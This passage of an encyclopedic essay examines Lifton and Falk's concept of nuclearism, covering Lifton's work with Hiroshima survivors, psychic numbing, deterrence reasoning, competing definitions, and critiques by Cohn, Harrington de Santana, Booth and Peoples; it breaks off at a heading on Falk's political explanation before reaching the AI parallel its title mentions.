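# Nuclearism: faith in nuclear weapons as a source of security and salvation, and its possible parallel in AI

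## Lifton, Falk and the nuclear debate they entered

Nuclearism is dependence on nuclear weapons as the answer to human problems, above all security. The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1926–2025) and Richard Falk (born 1930), a scholar of international law at Princeton University, popularized the term in their 1982 book *Indefensible Weapons*. They meant it as a diagnosis of governments and citizens who, in their view, had come to look for safety in the weapons that most endangered them. They argued that this attachment had psychological roots that arguments about strategy did not address. Defenders of nuclear weapons replied that this reliance was rational because the threat of retaliation had kept the great powers from fighting each other.

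### From Hiroshima to a theory of death

Lifton was nineteen and in medical school in August 1945. He later told Lindley, who interviewed him for the History News Network, that he had at first been "joyous" at the news of the bomb because it would end the war before he had to fight in it. He later served as an Air Force psychiatrist in Japan and Korea, and then wrote a study of "thought reform", the Chinese Communist programme of coerced political conversion.

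In the late 1950s, Lifton came to know a circle of antinuclear academics around the sociologist David Riesman in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their influence led him to visit Hiroshima in the early 1960s, while he was in Japan to study young people. He told Kory in *The Psycho-Historian* that he was stunned to find nobody had comprehensively studied what the bomb had done.

Earlier research on survivors had been narrower. *Healing a Sick World* (Zwigenberg, 2017) describes an American team that interviewed a random sample of survivors soon after the bombing, and a Japanese psychologist, Kubo Yoshitoshi, who surveyed fifty-four survivors and concluded that all of them had slowly adjusted. Both studies concentrated on panic and other immediate reactions, whereas Lifton asked how the experience still affected survivors seventeen years later.

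Lifton stayed for six months in 1962 and interviewed seventy-five survivors. By his account in Partisan Review (1970), he drew about half of them at random from an official list and chose the rest because they had long been active in atomic bomb problems. He looked for themes they shared, and conceded that his approach was partly speculative. A study of this design can show that a pattern of feeling exists, but it is much weaker evidence of how common the pattern is, particularly when about half the sample had made the bomb a public concern. Lifton also did not pretend to be neutral. He described the resulting book, *Death in Life* (1968), to Kory as his "scholarly contribution to antinuclear activism".

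Hiroshima survivors often spoke to Lifton about the end of everything, and only secondarily about war. In *The Wisdom of Survivors*, Lifton (2009) recalled a history professor who had looked down from a hill and found that Hiroshima no longer existed, and a physicist who had thought the world was ending as everything went dark around him.

Over the next decade Lifton turned from studying the bomb's victims to studying the people who had built it and argued for its use. *War Begets War* (Lifton, Crawford and Evangelista, 2025) traces this step directly to the survivors' testimony. He also developed a general psychology from what he had heard. In *The Broken Connection* (1979) he proposed that the human struggle with death, and the need to feel part of something that outlasts it, should take the central place that Freud had given to sexuality and instinct. Kirkus Reviews (1979) found the book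 impressive and often persuasive, but thought it open to much the same criticism as Freud's work, that no single principle can explain everything and that relying on one may mean explaining away a good deal.

### Psychic numbing and symbolic immortality

Much of the later argument depends on two of Lifton's terms from these years. The first is psychic numbing, a reduced ability or willingness to feel in the face of mass death or its threat. He first described it in survivors of the atomic bomb. Surrounded by the dead and dying, many survivors soon stopped feeling anything. Alvarez (1970) quotes Lifton's summary of the logic: "If I feel nothing, then death is not taking place". Lifton thought the numbing was useful at the time because it spared survivors a sense of complete helplessness. It was meant to be temporary, however, and became a problem when it lasted.

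Lifton then extended the idea of numbing to people who had never been near a nuclear explosion. Lifton (1970) asked how far the whole age had become prone to the survivor's numbing, and decades later he said in Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton* that people had taken in the hydrogen bomb's power to end the world and then pushed the knowledge out of awareness. This is a considerable stretch, because a survivor who feels nothing is shutting out something he has seen, while other people who feel nothing about nuclear war may be shutting out something they have imagined or may simply not be thinking about it.

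Symbolic immortality, the second term, is the sense of living on through something that survives one's own death. Lifton (1970) listed five ways in which people achieve it:

- through children and their descendants
- through religious belief in a life after death or some other spiritual victory over it
- through works and influence that persist
- through identification with nature
- through states of feeling so intense that time and death seem to vanish, as mystics report

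Lifton contrasted this symbolic sense of continuity with cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them, which he saw as a return to the literal quest for eternal life. He also did not consider symbolic continuity a way of denying death. For example, a person can know that he will die and still draw comfort from his grandchildren.

People can also move from one mode to another. Lifton's example was the Darwinian revolution, which shifted emphasis from the religious mode to the biological one, though never completely or without opposition. He thought that Hiroshima and the weapons built after it might mark another turning point, but one that undermined the existing modes more than it offered new ones, because a nuclear war could leave no descendants, readers or congregations.

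### Deterrence and the arms race

The policy that Lifton and Falk attacked rested on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening a retaliation that would cost the attacker more than it could gain. In its barest form the reasoning is a comparison. Let *G* be what the attacker hopes to gain, *C* the damage it would suffer in return, and *p* the likelihood, as the attacker sees it, that the victim both could and would strike back. A calculating attacker holds off when

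*p* × *C* > *G*

With conventional weapons, *C* is limited, and an ambitious government may decide that a war is worth the losses. Nuclear weapons raise *C* to the loss of most of a country's cities. Gaining a province isn't worth even a one-in-ten chance of that, so a fairly small *p* should be enough to deter an attack.

The value of *p* then matters a great deal, and it depends partly on whether the victim's weapons would survive a first strike. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and its enemy could destroy 950 of them in a surprise attack. The remaining fifty could still ruin the enemy. But a government that fears losing all 1,000 has reason to build more, to hide some in submarines, or to plan on firing at the first warning. The enemy sees the new missiles, cannot be sure whether they are for retaliation or for a surprise attack, and builds more as well. This is one way an arms race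 develops. Domestic politics, rivalry between armed services and the wish for a usable advantage also led governments to build more weapons.

By the early 1970s each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, a condition known as mutual vulnerability. Many strategists thought it stabilising. They reasoned that neither side would gain from starting a war if neither could protect its cities, and a 1972 treaty restricted missile defences accordingly. Lifton drew the opposite conclusion from the same condition. Peoples (2016) quotes him in *Redemption and Nutopia* as calling vulnerability the "central existential fact of the nuclear age". Lifton took security to mean feeling safe in surroundings one could rely on, and he thought no number of warheads could provide that.

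By public estimates, the United States had about 23,000 nuclear warheads in 1982, when Lifton and Falk wrote, and the Soviet Union had well over 30,000, out of a world total of 55,000 to 60,000. The total peaked a few years later. In 2026 nine countries hold roughly 12,000 warheads, almost four-fifths fewer than in 1982, and Russia and the United States have close to nine-tenths of them. Those two arsenals could still destroy either country many times over.

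### The setting of 1982

Public alarm about these weapons had come and gone. Fallout caused the alarm of the 1950s. *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Paul Boyer's 1984 study of American opinion, recounts how one series of American tests in 1954 spread radioactive ash over seven thousand square miles of the Pacific, and how strontium-90 turned up in wheat and milk by 1959. After a treaty moved most testing underground in 1963, concern fell and stayed low until the late 1970s. Relations between the superpowers then worsened again. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, NATO decided to station new missiles in Western Europe, and Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 with a large military build-up under way. ZNetwork's *Finish the Job* judges that officials on both sides talked rather glibly about waging nuclear war. Peace groups responded with a simple demand to halt the arms race as a first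 step towards abolition, and in June 1982 hundreds of thousands of people marched for it in New York. Doctors were prominent in the movement, and Lifton was active in Physicians for Social Responsibility and in its international counterpart, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985.

### *Indefensible Weapons*

Falk came to the subject through law. In 1965 he published an appraisal of the Shimoda case, in which a Tokyo court found that the atomic bombings had violated international law. He and Lifton had already edited a book together, *Crimes of War* (1971), a collection prompted by the Vietnam War, with the historian Gabriel Kolko as the third editor.

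Their joint book consists of two separately written sections with a shared preface and conclusion. Peoples notes that Lifton wrote the first, "Imagining the Real", and Falk the second, "The Political Anatomy of Nuclearism". A claim in one section may therefore not reflect the other author's view.

In his half of the book, on psychology, Lifton argued that people felt helpless before the weapons, refused to face that feeling, and took refuge in illusions, such as the belief that a nuclear war could stay limited or that a society could prepare for one and recover. His remedy, reflected in his title, was for people to picture what the weapons would actually do. Falk wrote the half on institutions. Connery (1983), in *[Book Review of] Indefensible Weapons, by Robert Jay Lifton and Richard Falk*, summarises it as a history of American efforts to keep the nuclear advantage, under policies that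 the public had no part in making and that officials justified by exaggerating the Soviet threat. Falk saw the deeper problem as war itself, along with the habit of doing whatever victory required.

Falk wanted the United States to give up the aim of staying ahead, but he did not ask for immediate and total disarmament. He seems to have thought that ten or so weapons would be enough for a strictly defensive purpose. Connery, a Jesuit who shared the goal of disarmament, found this number simplistic and thought that the book badly underestimated the Soviet Union. The number also complicates the book's argument, because anyone who would keep even ten warheads for defence accepts that nuclear weapons can provide some security. The disagreement is then partly about how much to rely on them.

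### Where the word came from

Lifton probably did not coin "nuclearism". Merriam-Webster dates the word's first known use, in the sense of dependence on or faith in nuclear weapons for national security, to 1960, two years before his interviews in Hiroshima. Dictionary.com dates the first record to between 1965 and 1970.

The idea appears in Lifton's work before he became associated with the word "nuclearism". *Death in Life* calls the bomb a "completely technological deity". In August 1970 he told Rich, in *After 25 Years, Bomb Awaits*, that Americans still relied on the bomb and continued to "build an illusion of security around it", when possessing it put them and everyone else in greater danger. This is the core of the later concept, though the word does not appear in the interview. He had adopted it by 1979 at the latest, when *The Broken Connection* included a chapter called "Nuclearism",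 and his book with Falk three years later used it in the subtitle.

Lifton kept using the term "nuclearism" broadly for the rest of his life. In September 2024, a year before his death, he told Crawford and Evangelista that dropping the bomb on Hiroshima had been an act of nuclearism. In August 1945 no other country had a nuclear weapon, so there was no nuclear attack to deter.

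## What nuclearism means and how it differs from deterrence

In their shared preface to *Indefensible Weapons*, Lifton and Falk defined nuclearism as "psychological, political and military dependence on nuclear weapons" and an "embrace" of them as the answer to many "human dilemmas" (quoted in Peoples). They thought security was the most ironic of these dilemmas.

The two halves of this definition describe different things. A country depends on nuclear weapons militarily if its war plans would fail without them, and politically if its alliances rest on a promise to use them. Its people depend on them psychologically if they would feel unsafe without them. "Embrace" adds approval to dependence, and "human dilemmas" extends the weapons' supposed uses well beyond defence. The "and" that joins the two halves is Peoples's addition. Without it, the second half could simply restate the first, so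 that depending on the weapons would already amount to embracing them. The wording doesn't settle which reading is right, and how to classify some of the harder cases depends on the answer.

### How Lifton's wording changed

Three years earlier, in *The Broken Connection*, Lifton had used stronger language, describing nuclearism as a secular religion whose believers turned to the weapons to relieve their anxiety about death and expected a kind of salvation from them. The 1982 definition includes none of this, so it would fit a defence ministry as well as a believer.

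Lifton (1987) returned to the emotional element in *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction*, where he called nuclearism an ideology. People who hold it, he wrote, depend on the weapons and cling to them for strength, protection and threat, "whatever the evidence that they do only the last". This is his most useful description of nuclearism, because it covers how nuclearists treat evidence as well as what they feel. He also applied the word to support for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme that President Reagan announced in 1983. Reagan presented the programme as a way to make nuclear weapons obsolete, but Lifton thought it would keep the arms race going and draw the whole society into it.

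In a lecture at Amherst College in November 2004, Lifton went further and defined nuclearism as "the worship of these weapons", according to Olanoff's student newspaper report, *Lifton condemns nuclear weapons; gives theory of atrocity*. This spoken remark probably shouldn't carry as much weight as the printed definitions, but it matches what he wrote elsewhere. After the Fukushima reactor accident of 2011, he wrote of a "world-destroying nuclear deity".

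Lifton's last definition was milder but broader. In an interview he and colleagues recorded in 2024, nuclearism is an embrace of nuclear weapons "to solve human problems". He applied the term to the ordinary reasoning behind deterrence, to talk of a nuclear "exchange", and to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had advocated using the bomb on Japan. Every nuclear-armed government hopes to solve some problem with its weapons, but few people worship them. A reader who switches between the definitions can therefore find nuclearism almost everywhere by using the 2024 wording and then describe it in the stronger terms of 1979.

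### Dependence, attachment and devotion

These definitions mix three claims. The first is that states depend on nuclear weapons, and the second is that people are emotionally attached to them. The third and most ambitious is that this attachment works like a religion, in that the weapons inspire awe, offer hope of rescue and give people a sense of lasting beyond their own deaths.

People can depend on something without being attached to it, as people with diabetes depend on insulin. In Japan, many voters dislike nuclear weapons, yet governments have for decades relied partly on an American promise of nuclear protection to defend the country. David Krieger, who led the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an American disarmament group, noted that the Japanese developed what people call a "nuclear allergy" after Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

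Attachment can also exist without devotion. An engineer may be proud of a missile he designed, and hate to see it scrapped, without expecting it to bring salvation. Attachment can even outlast dependence, for example if a government keeps a weapon that its planners no longer need. Keeping such a weapon would be better evidence of attachment than the size of an arsenal, although jobs, contracts and bureaucratic habit could also be the reason.

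Claims of dependence, attachment and devotion each need different evidence. War plans, budgets and alliance commitments can show that a government depends on nuclear weapons, but not that it is attached to them, because a government that loathed the bomb but feared its neighbour might build just as many weapons. To show attachment, a researcher needs to know what people feel, or at least whether they keep the weapons after the reasons for having them have gone. Showing devotion takes still more evidence, and religious language isn't enough, because people use it about many things they don't worship.

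### Deterrence, militarism and numbing

In deterrence theory, every term in the comparison *p* × *C* > *G* describes the attacker's prospects as the attacker sees them, and none describes the defender's feelings about its own weapons. Nuclearism is about why the people who hold nuclear weapons trust them. Deterrence and nuclearism can each be present without the other. Deterrence might work well for a government that believes in it only because missiles make it feel strong, and it might fail a government that studied the evidence carefully but was unlucky.

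Nuclearism and deterrence also lead to different behaviour. If fifty surviving missiles are enough to ruin an enemy, another fifty add little to deterrence. A government relying on deterrence should then either stop building or explain why it expects to lose more missiles in an attack. A government attached to the weapons will tend to want more regardless. But a large arsenal doesn't prove attachment, because planners who hope to destroy the enemy's missiles before launch need far more warheads than planners who only want to retaliate, and they can give a military reason for each one.

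Lifton did not accept this separation. He told interviewers in 2024 that deterrence always includes the possibility of using the weapons and can sometimes encourage a country to use them first, and that such thinking is itself a form of nuclearism. As an example he cited a moderate, the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye, whose *Nuclear Ethics* argued, in Lifton's paraphrase, for being neither a hawk who builds too many weapons nor a dove who builds too few, but an owl who builds the right number. Lifton replied that the phrase "nuclear ethics" contradicts itself, because using weapons that could end humanity can only be criminal.

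This is consistent as a moral judgement, but it weakens the diagnosis. If believing in deterrence is a form of nuclearism by definition, nuclearism can't also explain why people believe in deterrence. To explain that belief, nuclearism has to be identified by some independent sign, such as indifference to contrary evidence, that a believer in deterrence could lack. Many believers say they don't show any such sign and that they trust deterrence because of the record since 1945.

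Militarism, a readiness to organise a society around armed force, is broader than nuclearism and flourished long before 1945. Lifton compared nuclearism with "warism", an embrace of war itself, which he thought requires a high degree of militarism. A militarist may dislike nuclear weapons because they make war too destructive to fight, while someone who hates war may rely on them because he thinks they prevent it. Falk's argument that war was the deeper enemy therefore doesn't apply to everyone whom he and Lifton called nuclearists.

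Psychic numbing is a loss of feeling about what nuclear weapons do to human bodies, whereas nuclearism, at least in its stronger versions, is an attraction to what the weapons seem to offer. Lifton thought the two supported each other. As Peoples summarises his view, people must suppress what they know about the bomb's effects in order to keep assuming that it makes them secure. But numbing by itself is not a sign of nuclearism, since the Hiroshima survivors in whom Lifton first described numbing had no faith in the bomb.

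### Nuclear weapons and money

The political scientist Anne Harrington de Santana's explanation of governments' attachment to nuclear weapons relies much less on psychology. She borrowed from Karl Marx the idea of fetishism, the habit of treating a relation between people as if it were a natural property of a thing. Money is his main example. A coin buys bread because the baker expects other people to accept it, but everyone behaves as if the value were in the metal.

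Harrington de Santana argues that nuclear weapons have come to work in a similar way:

1. Any weapon has a use in battle and a separate value as a threat, just as a commodity has a use and a separate value in exchange.
2. For nuclear weapons the use in battle has nearly vanished, because an attack invites ruinous retaliation. States build them for the value of the threat.
3. That value depends on how other states respond to the threat, as the value of a coin depends on who will accept it.
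4. Governments nevertheless treat power as something the warhead contains, like its explosive force, and rank one another by who has warheads.

The ranking is partly written into law. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five countries that qualify are also the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. On this account, a new nuclear state becomes more powerful because others treat it as more powerful.

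Officials can understand all of this and carry on regardless, just as an economist who knows that money is a convention still wants to be paid. A government that doubts the magic of the bomb has to deal with other governments that may believe in it, so it acts on what it thinks they believe. This differs from Lifton's account, which located the problem in what people feel and refuse to feel, because a state could be caught up in nuclear fetishism even if nobody in its government felt attached to the weapons.

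The two accounts also lead to different remedies. Lifton wanted people to imagine the destruction vividly. Harrington de Santana warns that this can backfire, because fear of destruction is also the chief argument for deterrence and because frightening descriptions strengthen the association between the bomb and power. She would rather publicise what the arsenals have cost. The United States spent at least $5.5 trillion on its arsenal from 1940 to 1996, in 1996 dollars, and for much of that period nobody in government added up the total. In a later article, *Power, violence, and nuclear weapons* (2016), she criticised Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, for assumptions about power that let him present the weapons' violence as a source of security and therefore as good.

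The comparison with money is limited because a warhead, unlike a banknote, would keep its power if people stopped believing in it. In the deterrence comparison, *C* is mostly a physical quantity. Fetishism therefore explains the prestige of nuclear weapons better than it explains the fear of them.

### The language of defence professionals

In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, Cohn (1987) studied the civilians who worked out American nuclear strategy. In the summer of 1984 she was one of forty-eight college teachers at a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons and arms control. She then stayed for a year at the university centre for defence technology and arms control, where she attended lectures, interviewed graduate students and learned to talk like the analysts.

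Cohn called their language "technostrategic". They used "countervalue attack" to mean burning a city and "collateral damage" to mean dead people. A "clean bomb" released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation. Cohn found many of the men who talked this way charming, concerned and decent. She liked them, which made her more curious about how they could do the work.

Part of her answer came from noticing that the more she took part in conversations in this language, the less she feared nuclear war. She suggested that this was because the words were abstract, mastering them gave her a feeling of control over the weapons, and they described nuclear war from the position of someone using the weapons. To illustrate the last point, she compared a novelist's description of burned, faceless figures coming out of the dust with a general's remarks on keeping communications working in a "nuclear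 environment", and observed that nobody could describe those figures in the general's vocabulary. The analysts treated her as ignorant when she asked well-informed questions in plain English. They answered at length once she switched to their jargon, but she found that she could no longer express her own concerns.

Lifton had made a related point in 1982, writing that such euphemisms have an "anesthetizing quality". Cohn's account requires fewer assumptions than his. She arrived as a critic, with no devotion to the bomb, and a year of professional training was enough to reduce her fear. If her experience is typical, an institution can make people calm about nuclear weapons even if they have no attachment to them. The evidence is slight, since she was a single observer reporting on her own state of mind and nobody measured her fear before and after. Getting used to the subject might have had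 the same effect.

Cohn did see something like affection for the weapons. On a tour of a nuclear submarine, an officer asked the visitors whether they would like to pat a missile, and she heard a good deal of sexual imagery in lectures. But she warned against inferring anyone's motives from the imagery, because it came from the wider culture and not from these men. Himal Southasian's *Nuclearism, genocidal mentality and psychic numbing* is less careful. It cites her to support the view that people in the nuclear establishment usually suffer from deep fears of impotence, and it classes nuclearism as an individual pathology that does not reside in institutions. Her fieldwork suggests more the opposite, since she met ordinary people who had learned a shared way of talking at work.

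### Booth's two cultures and Peoples's "nutopianism"

Ken Booth, a scholar of international politics at Aberystwyth in Wales, used "nuclearism" to mean a culture that builds security on nuclear weapons. The term appeared in the title of *Beyond Nuclearism*, a chapter by Wheeler and Booth (1992) in a volume on security without nuclear weapons. In *Nuclearism, human rights and constructions of security (part 1)*, Booth (1999) contrasted this culture with one that builds security on human rights. He meant the security of human beings, not only that of states or regimes. This wider meaning of security adds to the irony in the 1982 definition, since a nuclear arsenal might keep a government safe from invasion while doing nothing for the citizens that government imprisons. Booth concluded that zero was the only rational number of nuclear weapons.

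Peoples objects that Booth, like Lifton and Falk before him, considered only weapons. When Booth wrote of "pro-nuclear" and "anti-nuclear" opinion, he meant opinion about bombs. Peoples concedes that his objection may look pedantic, but argues that the focus on weapons leaves nuclear energy, the other half of the nuclear age, unexamined. Critics who treat weapons as the whole problem may even repeat the fixation on them that they set out to criticise.

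Peoples calls the neglected half "nutopianism", his own blend of "nuclear" and "utopia". Nutopians are optimistic about civil nuclear power but aware of what nuclear weapons can do, and they believe that the atom's redeeming uses outweigh its destructive ones. An early example is H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which atomic bombs wreck the world's cities and the survivors then build a world republic with atomic-powered flying cars. Peoples finds a more sober version in President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in 1953, and in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up the bomb. One difficulty with this bargain is that reactors that produce electricity also produce plutonium, and enrichment plants that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs.

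Some writers had already extended the concept to nuclear power. Krieger defined nuclearism as the belief that nuclear weapons and nuclear power are both essential forms of progress that will keep the peace and improve human life "in the right hands". The concept's originators were more hesitant about this extension. Falk called nuclear power a "hubristic toss of the dice", but also asked whether advocates of disarmament should drop their objections to reactors if the risk of spreading weapons could be made small. After Fukushima, Lifton insisted that weapons remained the greater danger, but denied that the two technologies were really distinct. According to Truthdig's review of his book *The Climate Swerve*, he later criticised the climate scientist James Hansen for supporting nuclear power and called this position "climate nuclearism".

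Peoples is right that people have placed the same hopes of redemption in nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but it makes sense to keep the two kinds of faith separate because people can check most of what a reactor's supporters promise. For example, Peoples cites the engineer Derek Abbott's estimate that meeting the whole world's demand with nuclear power would take about 15,000 reactors, compared with about 430 in operation at the time. Anyone who disagrees can dispute the figures for uranium, sites or cost. A nuclear arsenal is supposed to prevent an attack, and that benefit is so hard to measure that faith in it can survive much longer.

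### Four test cases

A strategist might want her country to keep forty warheads on submarines, yet wish that nobody had invented them and be willing to give them up under a treaty that inspectors could enforce. Her country depends on the weapons, but she isn't attached to them and doesn't worship them. The 1979 and 2004 definitions exclude her, while the 2024 definition includes her. The 1982 definition includes her if dependence is enough, but not if she must also embrace the weapons. Krieger's definition would cover at least half of her outlook, since he lists the belief that nuclear weapons are a "necessary evil" among the marks of nuclearism.

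Lifton's response to a 1983 study by a Harvard group suggests that he would not have excused the strategist for her regret. *Living with Nuclear Weapons* acknowledged that a nuclear war would be terrible but held that people had to live with some risk of one. Lifton called it intellectually and morally scandalous. But if "nuclearism" covers this strategist, it puts her in the same category as the physicist Edward Teller, who by Lifton's account concluded from Hiroshima that his country should never stop making bigger weapons. The two would respond very differently to a good disarmament treaty, and a psychological concept should distinguish between them.

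The second case is a citizen who never thinks about the bomb. Liberties' *Against Nuclear Stoicism, or the Wisdom of Fear* compares the way societies have accommodated themselves to nuclear weapons with the way people live with the chance of a car accident or a shark attack, which they know is possible but don't constantly feel. This citizen may be numb or just busy. Her government relies on nuclear weapons on her behalf, but she has not embraced them as the solution to anything. Calling her a nuclearist would make the word mean only that she lives in a country that relies on nuclear weapons. Lifton and Falk had a better term for her condition, passivity, which they both saw as an obstacle to change.

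A leader who wants the bomb for prestige fits the 1982 definition well. National standing is one of the "human dilemmas" that a weapon might seem to solve, and he may embrace the bomb as the solution even if he has no threat to deter. India's programme shows how hard it is to isolate such a motive. Some scholars argue that strategic considerations alone can't explain the programme and that India also wanted status, whereas Krieger attributes it to fear of China. Even a leader who cared only about status would be under no illusion if other governments do give nuclear powers more respect. Harrington de Santana's theory describes him better than Lifton's psychology does, because any mistake belongs to the whole system of states.

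Falk is the most awkward case, because he would have kept ten or so nuclear weapons. By Cohn's figures, the ten warheads on a single MX missile, the newest American land-based type in the 1980s, had a combined explosive power some 250 to 400 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A country that kept such a force would be depending on nuclear weapons, and any deterrent effect would rest on the possibility of using them, which is exactly what Lifton condemned in 2024. If dependence is sufficient for nuclearism, then Falk, who developed the concept with Lifton, was recommending a small amount of it.

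Falk could reply that nuclearism is a matter of degree and that ten warheads are very few, but the number of warheads measures a government's dependence on them, not its state of mind. A government could have blind faith in ten warheads or rely on a thousand reluctantly and after careful reasoning. The phrase "whatever the evidence" in Lifton's 1987 definition gives a better dividing line. By that test, Falk with his ten warheads and the strategist with her forty are not nuclearists if they would give them up once the weapons no longer made anyone safer. The word then applies to people whose confidence in the weapons exceeds the evidence and does not fall when the evidence gets worse.

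## How Lifton and Falk explained dependence on the bomb

Lifton and Falk both thought people trusted nuclear weapons far more than the evidence supported. Lifton looked for the cause in the fear of death, while Falk looked for it in how governments handle power and secrets.

### From the image of extinction to attachment

Lifton's explanation has four steps:

1. Nuclear weapons put an image of human extinction into people's minds.
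2. The image damages symbolic immortality, since nobody can live on through children or works if no people are left.
3. People feel helpless, refuse to face the feeling and go numb.
4. They attach themselves to the most powerful thing available, which is the weapons that frightened them to begin with.

Lifton pointed out in his 1987 essay that people can picture the world going on after their own death, which is why they buy life insurance and write wills. Extinction would end that world too, and he thought people had no experience that could help them picture this, so they sensed that it would be absolutely final but had only a vague idea of its details. The first step assumes that most people have this awareness. Lifton believed they did, but it's hard to think of an observation that would count against his view, because he also wrote that no particular symptom came only from the nuclear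 threat and that nothing in a person's life was completely free of it.

The image may also be inaccurate. In *Critique of nuclear extinction*, Martin (1982) found little or no scientific basis for the idea that a global nuclear war could kill most or all of the world's population. A year later, other scientists proposed the theory of nuclear winter, in which smoke and dust block the sun and plants die, and Lifton relied on it heavily. By 1986, new findings had cast doubt on some of the early results. Lifton replied in a note that, psychologically, it didn't matter whether a nuclear winter would destroy all life, because the phrase stood for the idea of a "nuclear end". This reply is fair for the first step of his argument, since a false image can frighten people as much as a true one, but it is more of a problem for the rest, which sorts beliefs about nuclear war into truths and illusions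 and counts nuclear winter among the truths.

The damage that the image of extinction does to symbolic immortality should depend on how a person hopes to live on. Connery objected that Catholics expect a real and personal afterlife, although he granted that the prospect of imminent extinction would affect anyone profoundly. If Lifton is right, people who firmly expect heaven should be less attached to nuclear weapons than people who don't, which a survey could test.

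According to *Psychological Responses to Nuclear War* (Grossmark, 1990), a doctoral dissertation on Lifton's theory, Lifton predicted that people would turn away from the four modes of immortality that depend on history continuing and towards intense experience in the present, which needs no future. When Grossmark tested this on students in New York, a text about nuclear war produced no more of a shift than texts about other subjects.

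Lifton's argument then requires that helplessness lead to numbing rather than action. According to Grossmark, Lifton distinguished three degrees of numbing. In the most severe, which Hiroshima survivors experienced, the mind almost stops working. A milder degree helps people perform a task, as when a surgeon shuts out feelings that would interfere with an operation. In the mildest, the "numbing of everyday life", people function normally but have no emotional response to the nuclear threat, and they can talk comfortably about "nukes". Lifton thought this mildest degree was widespread, but his argument holds only if it is a defence against a painful feeling rather than mere inattention. The marches of 1982 also show that many people who felt threatened took action.

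The final step is the boldest, because people usually try to get away from what they fear. Lifton's concept of numbing included reaction formation, the psychoanalytic term for turning an unacceptable feeling into its opposite. Someone terrified by the bomb might come to admire it this way. Grossmark gives the example of Thomas Farrell, an American general who watched the first atomic test. Farrell wrote that its light had the beauty great poets dream about, though he may simply have found it beautiful.

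At this step, Lifton also treats nuclear weapons as a single thing. In 1982 Soviet warheads threatened Americans, who relied on their own warheads for security. A householder who buys a gun because his neighbour has threatened him with one hasn't embraced the gun that frightens him. Lifton could answer that American weapons provoked the Soviet Union into building more and so left Americans less safe. That may be true, but it is a claim about strategy, and the attachment Lifton describes looks irrational only if we accept it.

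### Seven illusions

Lifton listed seven illusions in which people took refuge from their helplessness:

- **Limit and control:** the two sides could fire a few warheads at military targets and then stop.
- **Foreknowledge:** people who know what to expect from the blast and fallout will be better off.
- **Preparation:** a city could evacuate its population in time.
- **Protection:** a shelter would save the people inside it. Grossmark quotes a senior Pentagon official who said in 1981 that everybody would make it if there were "enough shovels to go around".
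- **Stoic behaviour:** survivors would help each other like Boy Scouts and not worry unduly about radiation.
- **Recovery:** somebody would rebuild. Lifton and colleagues recall that the strategist Herman Kahn, when told that a policy could cost a city, would reply "we'll build a new city".
- **Rationality:** leaders would build up their arsenals and fight the war according to sensible calculations.

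Lifton thought that the Strategic Defense Initiative later replaced all seven with one "grand illusion" of complete protection.

Some of these beliefs are more clearly illusions than others. Nobody knows whether a nuclear war would stay limited, because two nuclear powers have never fought one. A shelter would be useless near the centre of an explosion, but a hundred miles downwind it could protect a family from fallout. Lifton's list is most convincing about an all-out war between the superpowers, in which thousands of warheads would destroy the hospitals, transport and farms needed for recovery. Foreknowledge is an odd item on the list, because his own remedy was for people to learn exactly what the weapons do. He presumably meant that such knowledge could help people prevent a war but not survive one.

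### Doubling and the "nuclear weapons self"

Illusions might keep the public calm, but Lifton used another idea, doubling, to explain how people who design warheads or choose targets can do their work while knowing a good deal about what the weapons do. Doubling means forming a second, partly separate self that can do work the ordinary self would find intolerable. The idea came from his study of the doctors who worked at Auschwitz.

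In *The Nazi Doctors*, Lifton (1986) gives the example of a physicist who is humane, devoted to his family and strongly opposed to violence. At work he forms a "nuclear-weapons self", which makes the weapons, argues that the country needs them and may even come to favour using them in a limited war. His decency at home helps to sustain this second self, because he believes he is just as humane when he makes bombs as when he is with his children.

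Lifton suspected that professionals were especially prone to doubling. Vietnam veterans had told him they were particularly hostile to military psychiatrists and chaplains. Soldiers revolted by the fighting had gone to these men, who helped them become strong enough to return to it. Lifton thought the psychiatrists could do this because they assumed that whatever a member of a healing profession did must heal.

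In the 1987 essay, Lifton wrote that doubling suppresses a nuclear strategist's fear of death and protects him from guilt through a "transfer of conscience". His conscience now concerns his duty to build the weapons, so he might feel guilty about neglecting the work but not about its purpose. His colleagues strengthen the second self by recognising it and by sharing assumptions that none of them examines, a habit the psychologist Irving Janis called "groupthink". Money and prestige also strengthen it.

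Lifton insisted that he was "not equating nuclear strategists (or anyone else) with Nazi doctors". He said he was applying a psychological mechanism that could occur in very different people and situations. Three years later he and the sociologist Eric Markusen extended the comparison to a whole book, *The Genocidal Mentality* (1990). The writer Ian Buruma criticised it in The New York Review of Books, and Lifton replied there in January 1991 that he and Markusen "in no way equate the Nazi and nuclear situations". Buruma called this untrue, pointing out that the subtitle was *Nazi Holocaust and Nuclear Threat* and that one chapter opened with an archbishop's description of Trident, the American missile submarine, as "the Auschwitz of Puget Sound". Kirkus Reviews acknowledged the book's many caveats but still found the analogy "overblown".

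Buruma also raised a more important objection, about intent. Many doctors in the death camps believed that killing Jews was necessary for ideological reasons, but he saw no evidence that any nuclear scientist thought killing Russians was good in itself. *The Counterculture's New Mind*, in First Things, similarly objected that the Nazi doctors took part in the crimes of a horrible regime while the nuclear scientists were trying to deter one. Lifton answered that intent becomes obscured in both cases. Strategists said in his interviews, and in more extensive ones by the psychologist Steven Kull, that they wanted to prevent war, but they also spoke of American superiority, a technological imperative and specific plans for using the weapons.

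These interviews show that strategists held inconsistent ideas about their work, as people in many jobs do, but not that anyone had formed a second self. Doubling is needed only if the ordinary self would find the work intolerable, and a strategist who believes his plans prevent a war has much less guilt to escape. Lifton also thought that doubling occurs to some degree in most lives, so finding it in a weapons laboratory wouldn't settle whether the work there was wrong.

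### Falk's political explanation

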